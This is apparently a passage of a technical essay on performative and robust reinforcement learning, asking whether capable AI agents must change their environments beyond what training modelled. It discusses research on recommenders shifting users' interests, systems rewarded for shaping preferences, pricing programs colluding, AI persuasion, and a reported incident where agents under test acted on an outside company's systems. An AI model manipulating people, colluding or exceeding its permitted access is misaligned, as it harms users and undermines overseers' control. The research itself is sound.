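Suppose nothing drifts, and the dispatcher re-optimises every week, sending the whole fleet first by one road and then by the other. The main road's rate swings between 0.66 and 0.96, and each swing adds 0.60 to the budget B needed for changes in the kernel. Over T weeks B reaches 0.6T, so a regret bound of order B^(1/3) · T^(2/3) grows in proportion to T and guarantees nothing. If the dispatcher uses the penalty of 0.2x² that made retraining settle, the swings die out, and B is about 2.0 however long the period, including the first move from the old mix. The size of the budget therefore depends on the algorithm and can't be fixed before the algorithm is chosen.

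Choosing the algorithm to suit the budget leads back to the same problem. For a known budget B, the best number of restarts is about B^(2/3) · T^(1/3), ignoring constants. Suppose each restart uses 1.2 of the budget, because the fleet moves onto the main road and back while it relearns the rates. Then L restarts use 1.2L, and the formula gives L = 1.44T, or more than one restart per step. If the road is a tenth as sensitive, it gives one restart about every 70 steps. This rough calculation suggests that a workable schedule exists only if the environment reacts weakly.

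Dynamic regret also stops being a good measure of performance, because its benchmark takes each week's kernel as given. At the stable share of 0.533, both roads have an on-time rate of 0.80, so the dispatcher has no dynamic regret. At the optimal share of 0.267, the main road's rate is 0.88, and the benchmark would send every truck that way. The dispatcher therefore has a regret of 0.059 a week, even though the overall on-time rate is 0.021 higher than at the stable share.

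In *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024) use a measure that counts the reaction. They study a learner facing an opponent whose policy in episode t is a function f_t of all the learner's policies so far. The policy regret is

max over π of Σ over t of { V(π, f_t(π, …, π)) − V(π_t, f_t(π_1, …, π_t)) }

where V is the learner's value against the opponent's policy. The comparison policy π faces the response that it would have caused if the learner had always used it. On this measure the dispatcher at 0.267 has no regret, and the one at 0.533 loses 0.021 a week.

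How well a learner can do depends on the kind of opponent:

- If the opponent can remember every past policy, some opponent makes the regret grow in proportion to T whatever the learner does. Nguyen-Tang and Arora's proof uses an opponent that remembers the learner's policy in the first episode.
- If its memory is short but its rule of response may change arbitrarily, the learner can need exponentially many episodes.
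- If the rule is also fixed, learning is still hard when the learner has exponentially many policies to choose from.
- If, in addition, the opponent responds similarly to similar policies, the regret grows only as √T.

The condition in the last case is similar to assuming low sensitivity, but it limits how abruptly the response changes from one policy to another rather than how large the response is. The learner can then use what it observed under one policy to predict the response to a similar one.

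The list of possible responses can also grow during deployment. *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (2022) gives an algorithm whose regret depends on how many different policies the opponent has used so far. The regret stays sublinear if that number grows more slowly than the square root of the number of episodes. Regret is measured against the best policy in hindsight, without accounting for how the opponent would have responded to a different policy.

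### Putting the reaction inside the model

A modeller can often remove a reaction by redefining the action. If the dispatcher's action is the share x, instead of one truck's route, its reward is the same function every week, 0.80 + 0.16x − 0.3x², and nothing reacts. Whether the main road's response falls outside the set fixed in advance therefore depends on how the modeller defines the action.

The change of model also affects what a pessimistic method does with the same records. If the action is each truck's route, a year of records contains about 10,400 main-road trips, so the penalty is tiny. If the action is the share, the same year contains 52 weeks at a share of 0.2 and none at any other, so the method stays at 0.2.

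Kehrenberg and colleagues use the example of a bank that predicts whether borrowers will default to show how far this approach extends. Predicting high risk leads to a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The bank could handle that effect by making its prediction depend on the interest rate. Customers may also change their payment habits because they know the model exists, which invalidates the correlations the model learned. Kehrenberg and colleagues consider this effect harder to fix.

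A modeller can try to handle such responses by adding other people's beliefs to the state. If drivers learn the fleet's habits by watching its trucks, their beliefs change through ordinary transitions that depend on the fleet's actions. This fails when people react to the policy itself, for instance because they have read the dispatch program. Their beliefs can then change before any truck moves, so the modeller has to treat the whole policy as the action.

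A set fixed in advance can always include reactions to the agent's own policy, but this makes learning much harder. An agent with two actions, ten states and five steps has 2⁵⁰ deterministic policies, about a thousand trillion. Nguyen-Tang and Arora prove that, in general, no learner facing an opponent that follows a fixed rule can avoid regret that grows with the number of policies. Ordinary reinforcement learning avoids this because what the agent learns about an action in one state applies to every policy that takes that action in that state.

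A further difficulty arises when agents must form beliefs about each other's beliefs. Suppose thieves wait on whichever of two roads they expect a valuable load to take, and the dispatcher tries to send it by the other. If neither side randomises, they cannot both predict correctly and act on their predictions. The grain of truth problem, as game theorists call it, is the general question of whether a class of strategies fixed in advance can contain the best responses to beliefs about that class.

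Nachbar proved that, in many repeated games, no class can meet four reasonable conditions at once. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) lists them:

- Each player learns to predict the others.
- The class stays the same under simple changes such as renaming the actions.
- The players do not randomise.
- Each player always has a nearly best response within the class.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) avoids this result by allowing randomisation. It constructs a class that contains every computable strategy and, for every reasonable prior over the class, a best response to that prior. The construction uses a reflective oracle, a theoretical device that lets a program query the behaviour of programs that use the same oracle, including its own. In principle, then, a class fixed in advance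 can contain agents that reason about each other. But the strategies in it are only limit-computable, which means that a program can approximate them ever more closely but has no way to compute how close it is. The paper also proves convergence only in the long run, so a designer could not use its result to derive a floor for the first month.

### Newcomb-like environments

Bell and colleagues call an MDP with an environment map a Newcomblike decision process. The environment need not respond rationally, unlike the other players in most games.

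The name comes from Newcomb's problem. An agent can take an opaque box alone, or take it together with a transparent box that contains a small sum. A predictor has already put a large sum in the opaque box if it expects the agent to take only that box. In Bell and colleagues' version, the predictor knows the agent's policy but not how its random choice will turn out. If the policy takes only the opaque box with probability p, taking only that box earns 10p on average, and taking both earns 5 + 10p. Taking both is better by 5 at every p, yet the policy's overall average is 5 + 5p, which is highest at p = 1.

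Many learning algorithms estimate the value of each action and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. Bell and colleagues prove that, if such a learner's policy converges and its estimates become accurate, the final policy must be ratifiable: every action it takes must be the best available, given that policy. Otherwise another action would eventually have a higher estimate, and the learner would shift toward it. Ratifiability is the counterpart of performative stability. In Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy always takes both boxes and earns 5, so the learner cannot converge to the policy that earns 10.

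The learner may also fail to converge. In the two-road problem, the only ratifiable policy sends 53.3 per cent of the trucks by the main road. An ε-greedy learner, which uses the option with the highest estimate except for occasional random trials, never settles on such a mix. Bell and colleagues also give limits on how often such a learner can use each action in the long run. For the two roads, their results imply that, if these frequencies settle at all, the dispatcher uses the side road almost all the time and gets 0.80. Occasional trials on the empty main road succeed 96 per cent of the time and gradually raise that road's estimate. When the fleet moves there, the success rate drops to 0.66 and the fleet soon goes back.

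Learners that mix actions more smoothly can do better. In one test, Death goes to whichever of two cities it predicts the agent will choose, and the best policy picks one of them with probability 2/3. A softmax learner, which chooses actions with higher estimated value more often, reliably found this policy if it reduced its randomness slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues construct a three-action problem in which a learner of this kind almost surely never converges, even though a ratifiable policy exists.

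These examples are deliberately extreme. Bell and colleagues believe that such dynamics are common when AI systems interact with other agents, but that most real situations are only partly Newcomb-like. For example, most of an autonomous car's surroundings respond to what the car does, and only some respond to the driving policy itself. Bell and colleagues suggest learning the value of whole policies directly, which avoids the problem in principle but may not be practical. In *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021) propose testing agents on a range of environments that simulate the agent and respond to what it would do.

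### Infra-Bayesianism

Infra-Bayesianism is a decision theory for agents whose models cannot contain the true environment, partly because that environment includes other agents that model them. Vanessa Kosoy and others began publishing work on it in 2020. The agent keeps a set of hypotheses without assigning them probabilities, and chooses the policy with the best worst-case value.

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built the first working version of infra-Bayesianism for reinforcement learning. Each hypothesis is an affine measure, made up of a probability distribution μ over histories, a weight λ and an offset b. It assigns a return f the value λ · E_μ[f] + b. The agent scores each policy π by the lowest value that any measure in a set Ψ(π) assigns to the return, and picks the policy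 with the highest score. Because the set may depend on the policy, the objective has the same form as robust optimisation with a decision-dependent set.

The offset keeps the agent's later choices consistent with its original plan. Suppose a policy sends one truck by the main road today and another tomorrow, and the road's on-time rate is 0.9 in a good mode and 0.6 in a bad one. Before the first truck leaves, the expected numbers of on-time arrivals are 1.8 and 1.2. If the first truck is late, the agent reduces each mode's weight to the probability of a late truck. It stores in the offset the value of the branch that did not happen:

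| Mode | Stored in the offset | Weight left | Weight × remaining value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.9 × 1.9 = 1.71 | 0.1 | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | 1.80 |
| Bad | 0.6 × 1.6 = 0.96 | 0.4 | 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 | 1.20 |

The totals are the same as before, so the worst case is still the bad mode. The agent then rescales the whole set together. If the set has only one member, this is ordinary Bayesian updating, and in Aryal and colleagues' tests such an agent behaved exactly like a Bayesian one.

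In the first of Aryal and colleagues' other experiments, an agent chooses between two options that each pay 1 with an unknown probability. These probabilities may change at every step, between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first option and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The agent always picks the second, whose probability of paying is never below 0.4. A robust policy with the same intervals would make the same choice, and Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would too.

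The second experiment is Newcomb's problem with 1 in the transparent box, 10 in the opaque box and a predictor with accuracy α. Taking only the opaque box is better when α is above 0.55, and the agent chose correctly throughout. It succeeded because it evaluated whole policies instead of separate actions. The designers gave it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so the result does not show that it could learn how an environment reacts.

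The third experiment does involve learning. One option gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but the agent does not know which is which. In a risky world, the better option also has a small chance of a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent does not assign a probability to the world being risky, while the greedy Bayesian agents start with a fixed probability.

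| True chance of a risky world | Agent | Median regret | Runs with a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 0.99 | Bayesian, prior 0.99 | 9.6 | 4% |
| 0.99 | Bayesian, prior 0.01 | 609.6 | 65% |
| 0.01 | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 0.01 | Bayesian, prior 0.01 | 0.4 | 1.5% |

The worst-case approach avoided the heavy losses of an agent with a badly wrong prior. But in mostly safe worlds its median regret was 39.6, about a hundred times that of a Bayesian agent with the right prior. This regret is 99 times the difference of 0.4 between the two options, so the worst-case agent evidently took the worse one nearly every time. The trap is present or absent from the start and does not depend on the policy, so this experiment tests robustness to a wrong prior and not to a reaction.

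The implementation handles only stateless problems with a finite number of outcomes and small sets of hypotheses, and its regret still grows in proportion to time. Aryal and colleagues describe it as a proof of concept.

### Environments that forgive mistakes

Ryabko and Hutter (2008), in *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence*, ask when an agent can learn to act optimally if the environment may depend in any way on everything the agent has done. They assume that the true environment, including how it reacts to the agent, belongs to a known, countable set, which may be infinite.

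Ryabko and Hutter's main condition is that each environment on the list must be value-stable. In a value-stable environment, an agent that takes k bad actions and then learns which environment it is in can catch up with one that acted optimally from the start, except for a loss that grows more slowly than k. If the loss grows as √k, for example, an agent that takes 10,000 bad steps loses about 100 steps' worth of reward. For any countable list of such environments, they construct a policy whose long-run average reward is the best possible in whichever environment the agent is in. The policy acts on one hypothesis and regularly tests others under which it could earn a higher reward, discarding those that fail.

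They show that fast recovery is close to necessary. In their counterexample, action a always pays 1. In one environment on the list, action b never pays anything. In each of the others, b pays 2 once the agent has taken a at least a certain number of times and has then taken b more times in a row than it has taken a in total. After taking a 1,000 times, the agent therefore needs more than 1,000 consecutive uses of b to find out whether b pays anything. If b is worthless, an agent that keeps running such tests will see its average reward fall to at most about half of what was available after each one, but an agent that stops testing may miss the payment of 2 forever.

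A reaction that appears only after a long commitment creates the same difficulty. If other drivers take a year to adjust to a new route, the dispatcher must accept a year of poor results to find out whether the route becomes good.

In some environments, a mistake can do permanent damage, as when a depot loses its licence for good after one serious accident. Ryabko and Hutter show that an agent in such an environment can still secure the average reward that remains attainable after any finite run of mistakes, though that reward may be very low. All their results concern the long-run average, so a finite period of bad performance, however long, doesn't count against the policy.

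### What to measure

In a single domain, whether reactions fall outside the set depends on how far the kernel moves under the policy the optimiser would choose, compared with the radius the designer fixed beforehand. To show that reactions are especially likely to leave the set, a researcher must also compare them with drift.

A trial with twenty similar depots could measure both drift and the reaction to the policy. Each depot fixes an uncertainty set from its own records. Ten depots, chosen at random, then adopt the robust policy, while the other ten keep the old mix. The depots must be far enough apart that one fleet's choices don't affect another's roads. Drift affects both groups, but the reaction to the new policy appears only in the first. If the kernel left the set at eight of the ten depots with the new policy and at one of the other ten, the gap would be too large to attribute to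 chance. If it left the set equally often in both groups, drift would be the main problem.

To detect a fall in the main road's on-time rate from 0.90 to 0.85 four times out of five, a researcher needs only about 700 trips at each depot before the change and 700 after it. The comparison must cover the same road and action under both policies, because the overall on-time rate also changes with the mix of roads.

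The depots must adopt the policy openly and keep it until the rates stop changing. Switching policies at random each day would miss the response to a known policy, as it did with the careful cars. If the city plans road maintenance around the announcement, the trial may have to last for years.

Some depots should adopt intermediate shares, such as 0.3 and 0.5. If the main road's rate falls steadily as the share rises, the dispatcher can estimate how sensitive the rate is to the share and use that estimate to set a cap or a decision-dependent set. If the rate stays level up to a certain share and then drops sharply, a cap is safe only if it is below that share.

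## Whether capable AI agents must change their environments beyond what training modelled

The fleet strongly affects conditions on the main road because the fleet is large. A courier with a single truck could send it by either road and barely change the on-time rates, however good the courier's planning software. The claim that capable AI agents must change their environments beyond what training modelled tends to conflate what an agent can work out with how much it affects its surroundings.

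### What the claim says

Let Π be the set of policies an agent might adopt after deployment, P_π the kernel that results from policy π, and U the set of kernels that training covered. The agent can leave the modelled set if

P_π lies outside U for at least one policy π in Π

The claim is that this holds for every capable agent.

An agent that books a flight changes the state of the world but not its transition kernel. The kernel changes if the airline notices that agents are booking and starts to quote them different fares. The designers must also fix the uncertainty set U before deployment and keep it narrow enough to give a useful lower bound on performance. If U contained every possible kernel, the claim that capable agents must move the kernel outside U would be trivially false.

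A dispatcher who may send any share of the trucks by the main road satisfies the condition, because sending all of them moves that road's rate outside the original set. If the depot's owner allows only shares between 0.1 and 0.3, the rate stays inside the set. The claim is then false for this dispatcher, who is no less capable than before.

### Why capability might make it true

A more capable agent can carry out more policies. Adding policies to Π can add to the kernels that might result but can't remove any, so it can't lower the chance that one of them falls outside a fixed U, and may raise it.

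Companies can also run many copies of an AI model at once. In a fleet of a thousand trucks, with the main road's sensitivity at 0.3, each truck that moves to that road lowers the road's rate by 0.0003, so 167 moves exceed a radius of 0.05. Copies of one model tend to choose alike, whereas the choices of a thousand separate firms might partly cancel out. An update to the model can move all the trucks on the same morning.

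Capable agents can also treat each person differently. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, model applicants who change their features to obtain a favourable decision, and prove that a firm has the most influence when it can fully personalise its decisions. Suppose ten applicants have credit scores of 1 to 10, and each would raise their score by up to 2 points to get a loan. A lender with a single threshold of 6 moves only the applicants at 4 and 5, which raises the average score by 0.3. A lender who sets each applicant's threshold 2 points above their present score raises the average by 2.

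Finally, agents increasingly work among people and programs that adapt to them, as rival sellers adapt to a competitor's prices. Even a single agent can provoke such a response if the other side is watching for it.

### Performative power

Hardt and colleagues give a measure of how much a firm can move the people it deals with. The firm's performative power is

max over actions f of the average over participants u of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

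Here z(u) is participant u's current data, z_f(u) is what the data would be if the firm took action f, and dist measures how far apart the two are. The definition requires only the causal effect of the firm's actions, not a model of the market or of the firm's goals.

If performative power is low, a firm loses little by ignoring reactions. Let L be the most a model's loss can change per unit of change in the data. Then

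loss of the model trained on past data ≤ loss of the best model + 4L · power

where each loss is measured after deployment. No action moves participants further than the power from where they are now, so the data under two different deployments differ by at most twice the power. Switching a model from the old data to the data it produces itself thus changes its loss by at most 2L · power. Comparing the two models takes that step once for each, which gives the 4. With L = 1 and a power of 0.01, accounting for reactions could improve the loss by at most 0.04.

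Performative power can also bound the change in the transition kernel. If an agent meets participants at random and dist measures how far each one's responses shift, the average response moves by no more than the performative power. An uncertainty set with that radius therefore covers the effects of every action open to the firm. If training uses such a set, an agent limited to those actions cannot change its environment beyond what training modelled.

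Hardt and colleagues show that a capable firm can have very little power. In their model, a firm has power only if participants value its service more than their alternatives, and its power is at most proportional to that difference. Even a valuable service gives no power in one case with two competing lenders. Applicants go to whichever lender has the lower threshold, and competition has already pushed both thresholds down to the lowest level at which lending does not lose money, so neither lender can profitably go lower. If one raises its threshold, applicants go to the other without changing their scores.

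This result concerns one firm acting alone. If both lenders raised their thresholds together, applicants would have nowhere else to go and would have to change their scores. In a model with many identical firms, colluding firms together have the power of a monopoly. Competing companies that build their products on one AI model might be in a similar position without any agreement, because an update from the supplier would change all their decisions at once.

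### Effects in simulation

An agent may also have a reason to change its environment. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, define auto-induced distributional shift as a change in an algorithm's inputs caused by its own behaviour. For example, a news recommender can raise its accuracy by predicting clicks better or by making its users easier to predict. The paper calls the incentive to make users easier to predict hidden if the algorithm behaves as if it were absent, and examines which changes to the training method cause the algorithm to act on it.

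In the first test, a model predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is 0. But if the model predicts more than 0.5 for one number, the other has no variance at the next step. A prediction just over 0.5 is enough to do this, and it adds about 0.25 to the current squared error.

In the second test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting earns 0.5 more than cooperating in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by 1. Krueger and colleagues set the agent to count only the current reward, so it should have defected every time.

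Ordinary learning algorithms almost always behaved as intended in the main tests. Many failed when population-based training was added, even though the reward and the instruction to ignore the future stayed the same. Population-based training runs several learners side by side, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and varies their settings. It compares learners on results that include the benefits of their earlier moves, so it tends to keep those that happened to cooperate. Q-learning, another standard method, failed in three of five runs even without population-based training, and in those runs the agent cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time.

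Krueger and colleagues then built a toy news recommender in which showing a type of article increases a user's interest in it, and users who dislike the top article come back less often. Over 20 trials, population-based training made the recommender more accurate sooner, and it also changed users' interests and the mix of users faster. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user usually dominated. Among recommenders of equal accuracy, population-based training produced more of this shift above 60 per cent accuracy and less below it.

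The 60 per cent threshold is some evidence that stronger learners exploit influence that weaker ones miss. But the experimenters had built the influence into the simulation, and ordinary recommenders changed the users too. The learners also trained in the environment where they were tested, so the users' changes did not take the learners outside their training conditions, and any surprise for the designers would come from how the learners raised their accuracy.

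Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by rotating learners through copies of the environment, so that the benefit of each learner's influence went to its successor. This worked in the two small tests, though it sometimes failed when there were few learners. It did not work in the recommender.

When people's tastes change, the reward function changes as well as the transition kernel. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model this with a dynamic reward MDP, in which the system can influence the preferences by which people judge it. Suppose a viewer rates documentaries 6 and quiz shows 5, but after a month of quiz shows rates quiz shows 8 and documentaries 4. That month was worse than a month of documentaries by the earlier ratings, but better by the later ones. A system trained on the later ratings would learn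 to choose quiz shows, and would have been rewarded for changing the viewer's taste.

Carroll and colleagues argue that training methods which assume fixed preferences can reward a system for influencing people's preferences, even if no one intends it. Limiting how far ahead the system optimises may partly help. They compare eight definitions of what it would mean to serve someone whose preferences change, and find that each either permits unwanted influence or is too cautious to be useful. A designer who models how preferences change may therefore still not know which ratings to maximise. This is a theoretical result about what training rewards, and it does not measure how much deployed systems change people.

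*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano et al., 2020) simulates a market in which Q-learning programs set prices against one another. The programs learned, without communicating, to charge more than the competitive price. When one cut its price, the others cut theirs too, and prices then gradually returned to the higher level. A seller that estimated demand while such rivals held their prices steady would overestimate the gain from a discount.

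### Experiments with people

Studies of real people provide stronger evidence of the size of the effects than simulations do, though researchers have mostly measured how individuals respond to a single change.

Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured how far a search engine can steer its users. For their study, 85 people installed a browser extension that randomly rearranged their search results during everyday use. Over five months it recorded 56,971 clicks, nearly all of them on Google. Moving the first result down one place cut its share of clicks from 43 to 24 per cent. On searches that displayed a shopping box, the combination of advertisements, boxes and a drop of one place reduced the first result's clicks by 66 per cent.

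The result shown first received the most clicks on average, even when the experimenters had put it there. If a search engine checked its ranking against these clicks, they would therefore roughly confirm it, though the ranking had caused many of them. Google's order did reflect relevance to some extent, since its usual first result drew more clicks in first place than the other results did when placed there.

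Mendler-Dünner and colleagues estimate the effect on a whole website by multiplying the steering effect by the share of its traffic that passes through the search engine. Suppose 80 per cent of a site's referrals come from Google, and in 70 per cent of those the site is among the top two results. If rearranging the page removes about 53 per cent of the clicks in those positions, Google can redirect about 30 per cent of the site's referrals. An engine with the same effect on its own users but only 1 per cent of the referrals could redirect about 0.4 per cent. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, conclude that performative power is large only when control over local traffic and market share are both large.

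The participants were people the researchers knew or contacted directly, not a random sample of users. The researchers kept the changes small so that one search would not affect the next. They note that the European Commission had to stop a similar experiment on Bing after a week because users were sensitive to the worse results. The figures therefore measure immediate responses to a rearranged page, not what users and websites would do if a new arrangement became permanent.

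Persuasion is a more direct test of whether capability increases influence. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to an AI system or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included members of the public, professional canvassers and elite debaters, some of whom returned after practising against the AI that had beaten them. The table gives the change in agreement compared with a conversation about a neutral topic.

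| Persuader | Change in agreement (points) | Words per reply | Seconds to reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 54 | 95 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 59 | 110 |
| AI limited to human speed and length | About 9.7 | 55 | 92 |
| AI | 13.9 | 294 | Under 1 |

A designer could use the human results to build a set of plausible responses to persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated an effect for each human persuader in the first two experiments, and the highest of the 318 estimates was 9.9 points. The unrestricted AI's effect was 13.9 points, so people responded to it more strongly on average than to any of those human persuaders.

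Limiting the AI to human speed and message length brought its effect back inside the range without making the model less capable. The unrestricted AI's advantage had come largely from volume. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, while the limited one made about 12. This suggests that the unrestricted AI took actions that the human records did not cover, and that people had not changed how they respond to persuasion.

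The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, the effect of the same AI conversations had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In a separate experiment, the AI had raised charity donations more than professional canvassers had, by 14.7 per cent of a £1 bonus, but the researchers found no effect on a new donation about four and a half months later. The follow-up was not in the original registered plan.

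As with search, the effect on a population depends on how many people the system reaches. If an AI system held one such conversation with 1 per cent of a population, the average attitude would move by about 0.13 points that day and 0.02 points some months later, assuming nobody passed the arguments on. The participants were paid to take part, and a typical political conversation lasted 14 minutes. It is hard to keep people talking that long if they haven't agreed to it.

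The experiments also could not show how people would react if they knew AI was being used to persuade them, because participants were not told whether their partner was a person or an AI. If people came to distrust persuasive messages from AI systems, the same message would have a different effect, and the kernel would have changed. Hackenburg and colleagues consider this possible but note that research has not found that labelling messages as AI-generated makes them less persuasive.

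### Effects in deployment

In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied pricing software in actual use at German fuel stations after it became widely available in 2017. Margins rose at stations that adopted the software if they had local competitors, but not otherwise. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them had adopted. A station owner could not have learned from records of the first months, when a rival still set prices by hand, what would happen once the rival used software too. The researchers had to infer adoption dates from changes in pricing patterns, so the comparison is less secure than a randomised trial.

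Website owners have also responded to AI programs. In 2025 Cloudflare, which delivers and protects web pages for many sites, announced that it would block AI crawlers (programs that collect pages for AI companies) by default on sites new to its service. It also offered a tool that sends crawlers into a maze of decoy pages if they ignore a site's instructions. The same year, Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company, over a browser agent that shopped on Amazon for its users. An agent trained on pages as people see them may therefore be refused access or shown different pages. These examples mostly concern crawlers, though, and do not show how often this happens to agents.

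A website can block even a small agent, so limited scale does not guarantee that the agent's surroundings will match training. If the site added the block because of other companies' crawlers, the block is drift from the designer's point of view, because it would have been there whatever this agent did. For developers as a group it is a reaction, but a trial that removed only this agent would not reveal that. If the site blocks the agent because of its own rapid clicking, the block is a reaction from that designer's point of view too.

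Restrictions on what an agent may do protect the environment only if the agent stays within them. In August 2026, OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and a separate investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, both reported that OpenAI agents under test had acted on an outside company's systems in July. The incident shows that the designers had modelled the environment too narrowly, but not necessarily that the environment had reacted to the agents.

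### Training in environments that already contain agents

Designers can try to include other agents' responses in the training environment. *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how to build simulated economies for this purpose. At each step, simulated households, firms and banks update their beliefs, choose actions and change their own finances. Their combined choices determine prices and other market conditions, and the rules of the market may then change too. An AI agent trained in such an economy could learn that its purchases raise prices, or that its rivals' expectations change when it changes its strategy. Its designers could then add the improved agent to the simulation and train the next one against it.

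If the simulated participants respond as real ones do, the modelled set may already contain the kernel that a new policy produces. This is the best case against "must", because the agent could influence its environment without surprising its designers. Its weak point is the accuracy of the simulated responses. Han and colleagues require the simulated participants to behave like real economic actors, and report evidence that language models show systematic biases in some economic decisions. Their survey finds that most existing systems are at the lower levels of development. Few have participants that improve themselves or rules that change from within, and few keep checking their results against real data.

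Real-world records can also help. Hackenburg and colleagues cite studies showing that AI systems write a growing share of social media posts and that hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots each week. Newer data therefore include more interactions between people and AI, but they describe people's responses to systems already in use. As with the fuel stations, they may not cover what happens once most other participants have also adopted a system.

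### What would settle the word "necessarily"

Researchers can confirm the claim for one agent by finding a single policy within its reach that takes the kernel outside U, but to refute it they have to rule out every such policy. A trial estimates the effects of only the policies it tests, so measurements alone can give a lower bound on performative power but not an upper bound.

Limits on an agent's reach can keep the changes it causes within the range that training modelled. Suppose an agent contacts at most 10 per cent of the people in its environment, and no contact changes anyone's probability of a given response by more than 0.3. If everyone else stays the same, the average probability moves by at most 0.03, which is within a modelled radius of 0.05 whatever policy the agent chooses. The bound fails if people influence each other, or if one contact leads a website to block every copy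 of the agent.

A single counterexample would refute the claim that every capable agent must change its environment beyond what training modelled. An agent that writes mathematical proofs for a program to check could be very capable, but if the checker applies the same rules to every submission and the agent has no other way to act, the environment's transition kernel stays fixed. A defender of the claim could reply that people will read the proofs and change the questions they ask. This reply expands the environment to include the readers, and the agent's capability does not determine whether their new questions fall outside what training modelled.

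To test a narrower claim, about agents with broad permissions working among people and other programs, researchers would need to vary capability separately from scale. They could deploy four models of increasing capability, each with few or many copies and with narrow or broad permissions, for a total of 16 combinations. As in the trial with twenty depots, they would fix U for every site beforehand and measure drift at similar sites that have no agent. Identical test accounts could repeat the same actions before and after deployment.

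If the kernel left U only where there were many copies or broad permissions, and did so at every level of capability, scale and access would explain the result better than capability. If it also left U more often with stronger models when copies and permissions were held fixed, capability would have its own effect. With ten sites per combination, even if the kernel left U at all ten, the true rate could be as low as about 74 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. If it left U at all of 60 sites, that lower bound would be about 95 per cent. Trials can show that the rate is close to 100 per cent for the kinds of deployment they sample, but showing that capable agents necessarily move the kernel out of U would require a proof from assumptions about the agent and its surroundings. Capability alone is not a sufficient assumption, as the example of the proof-writing agent shows.
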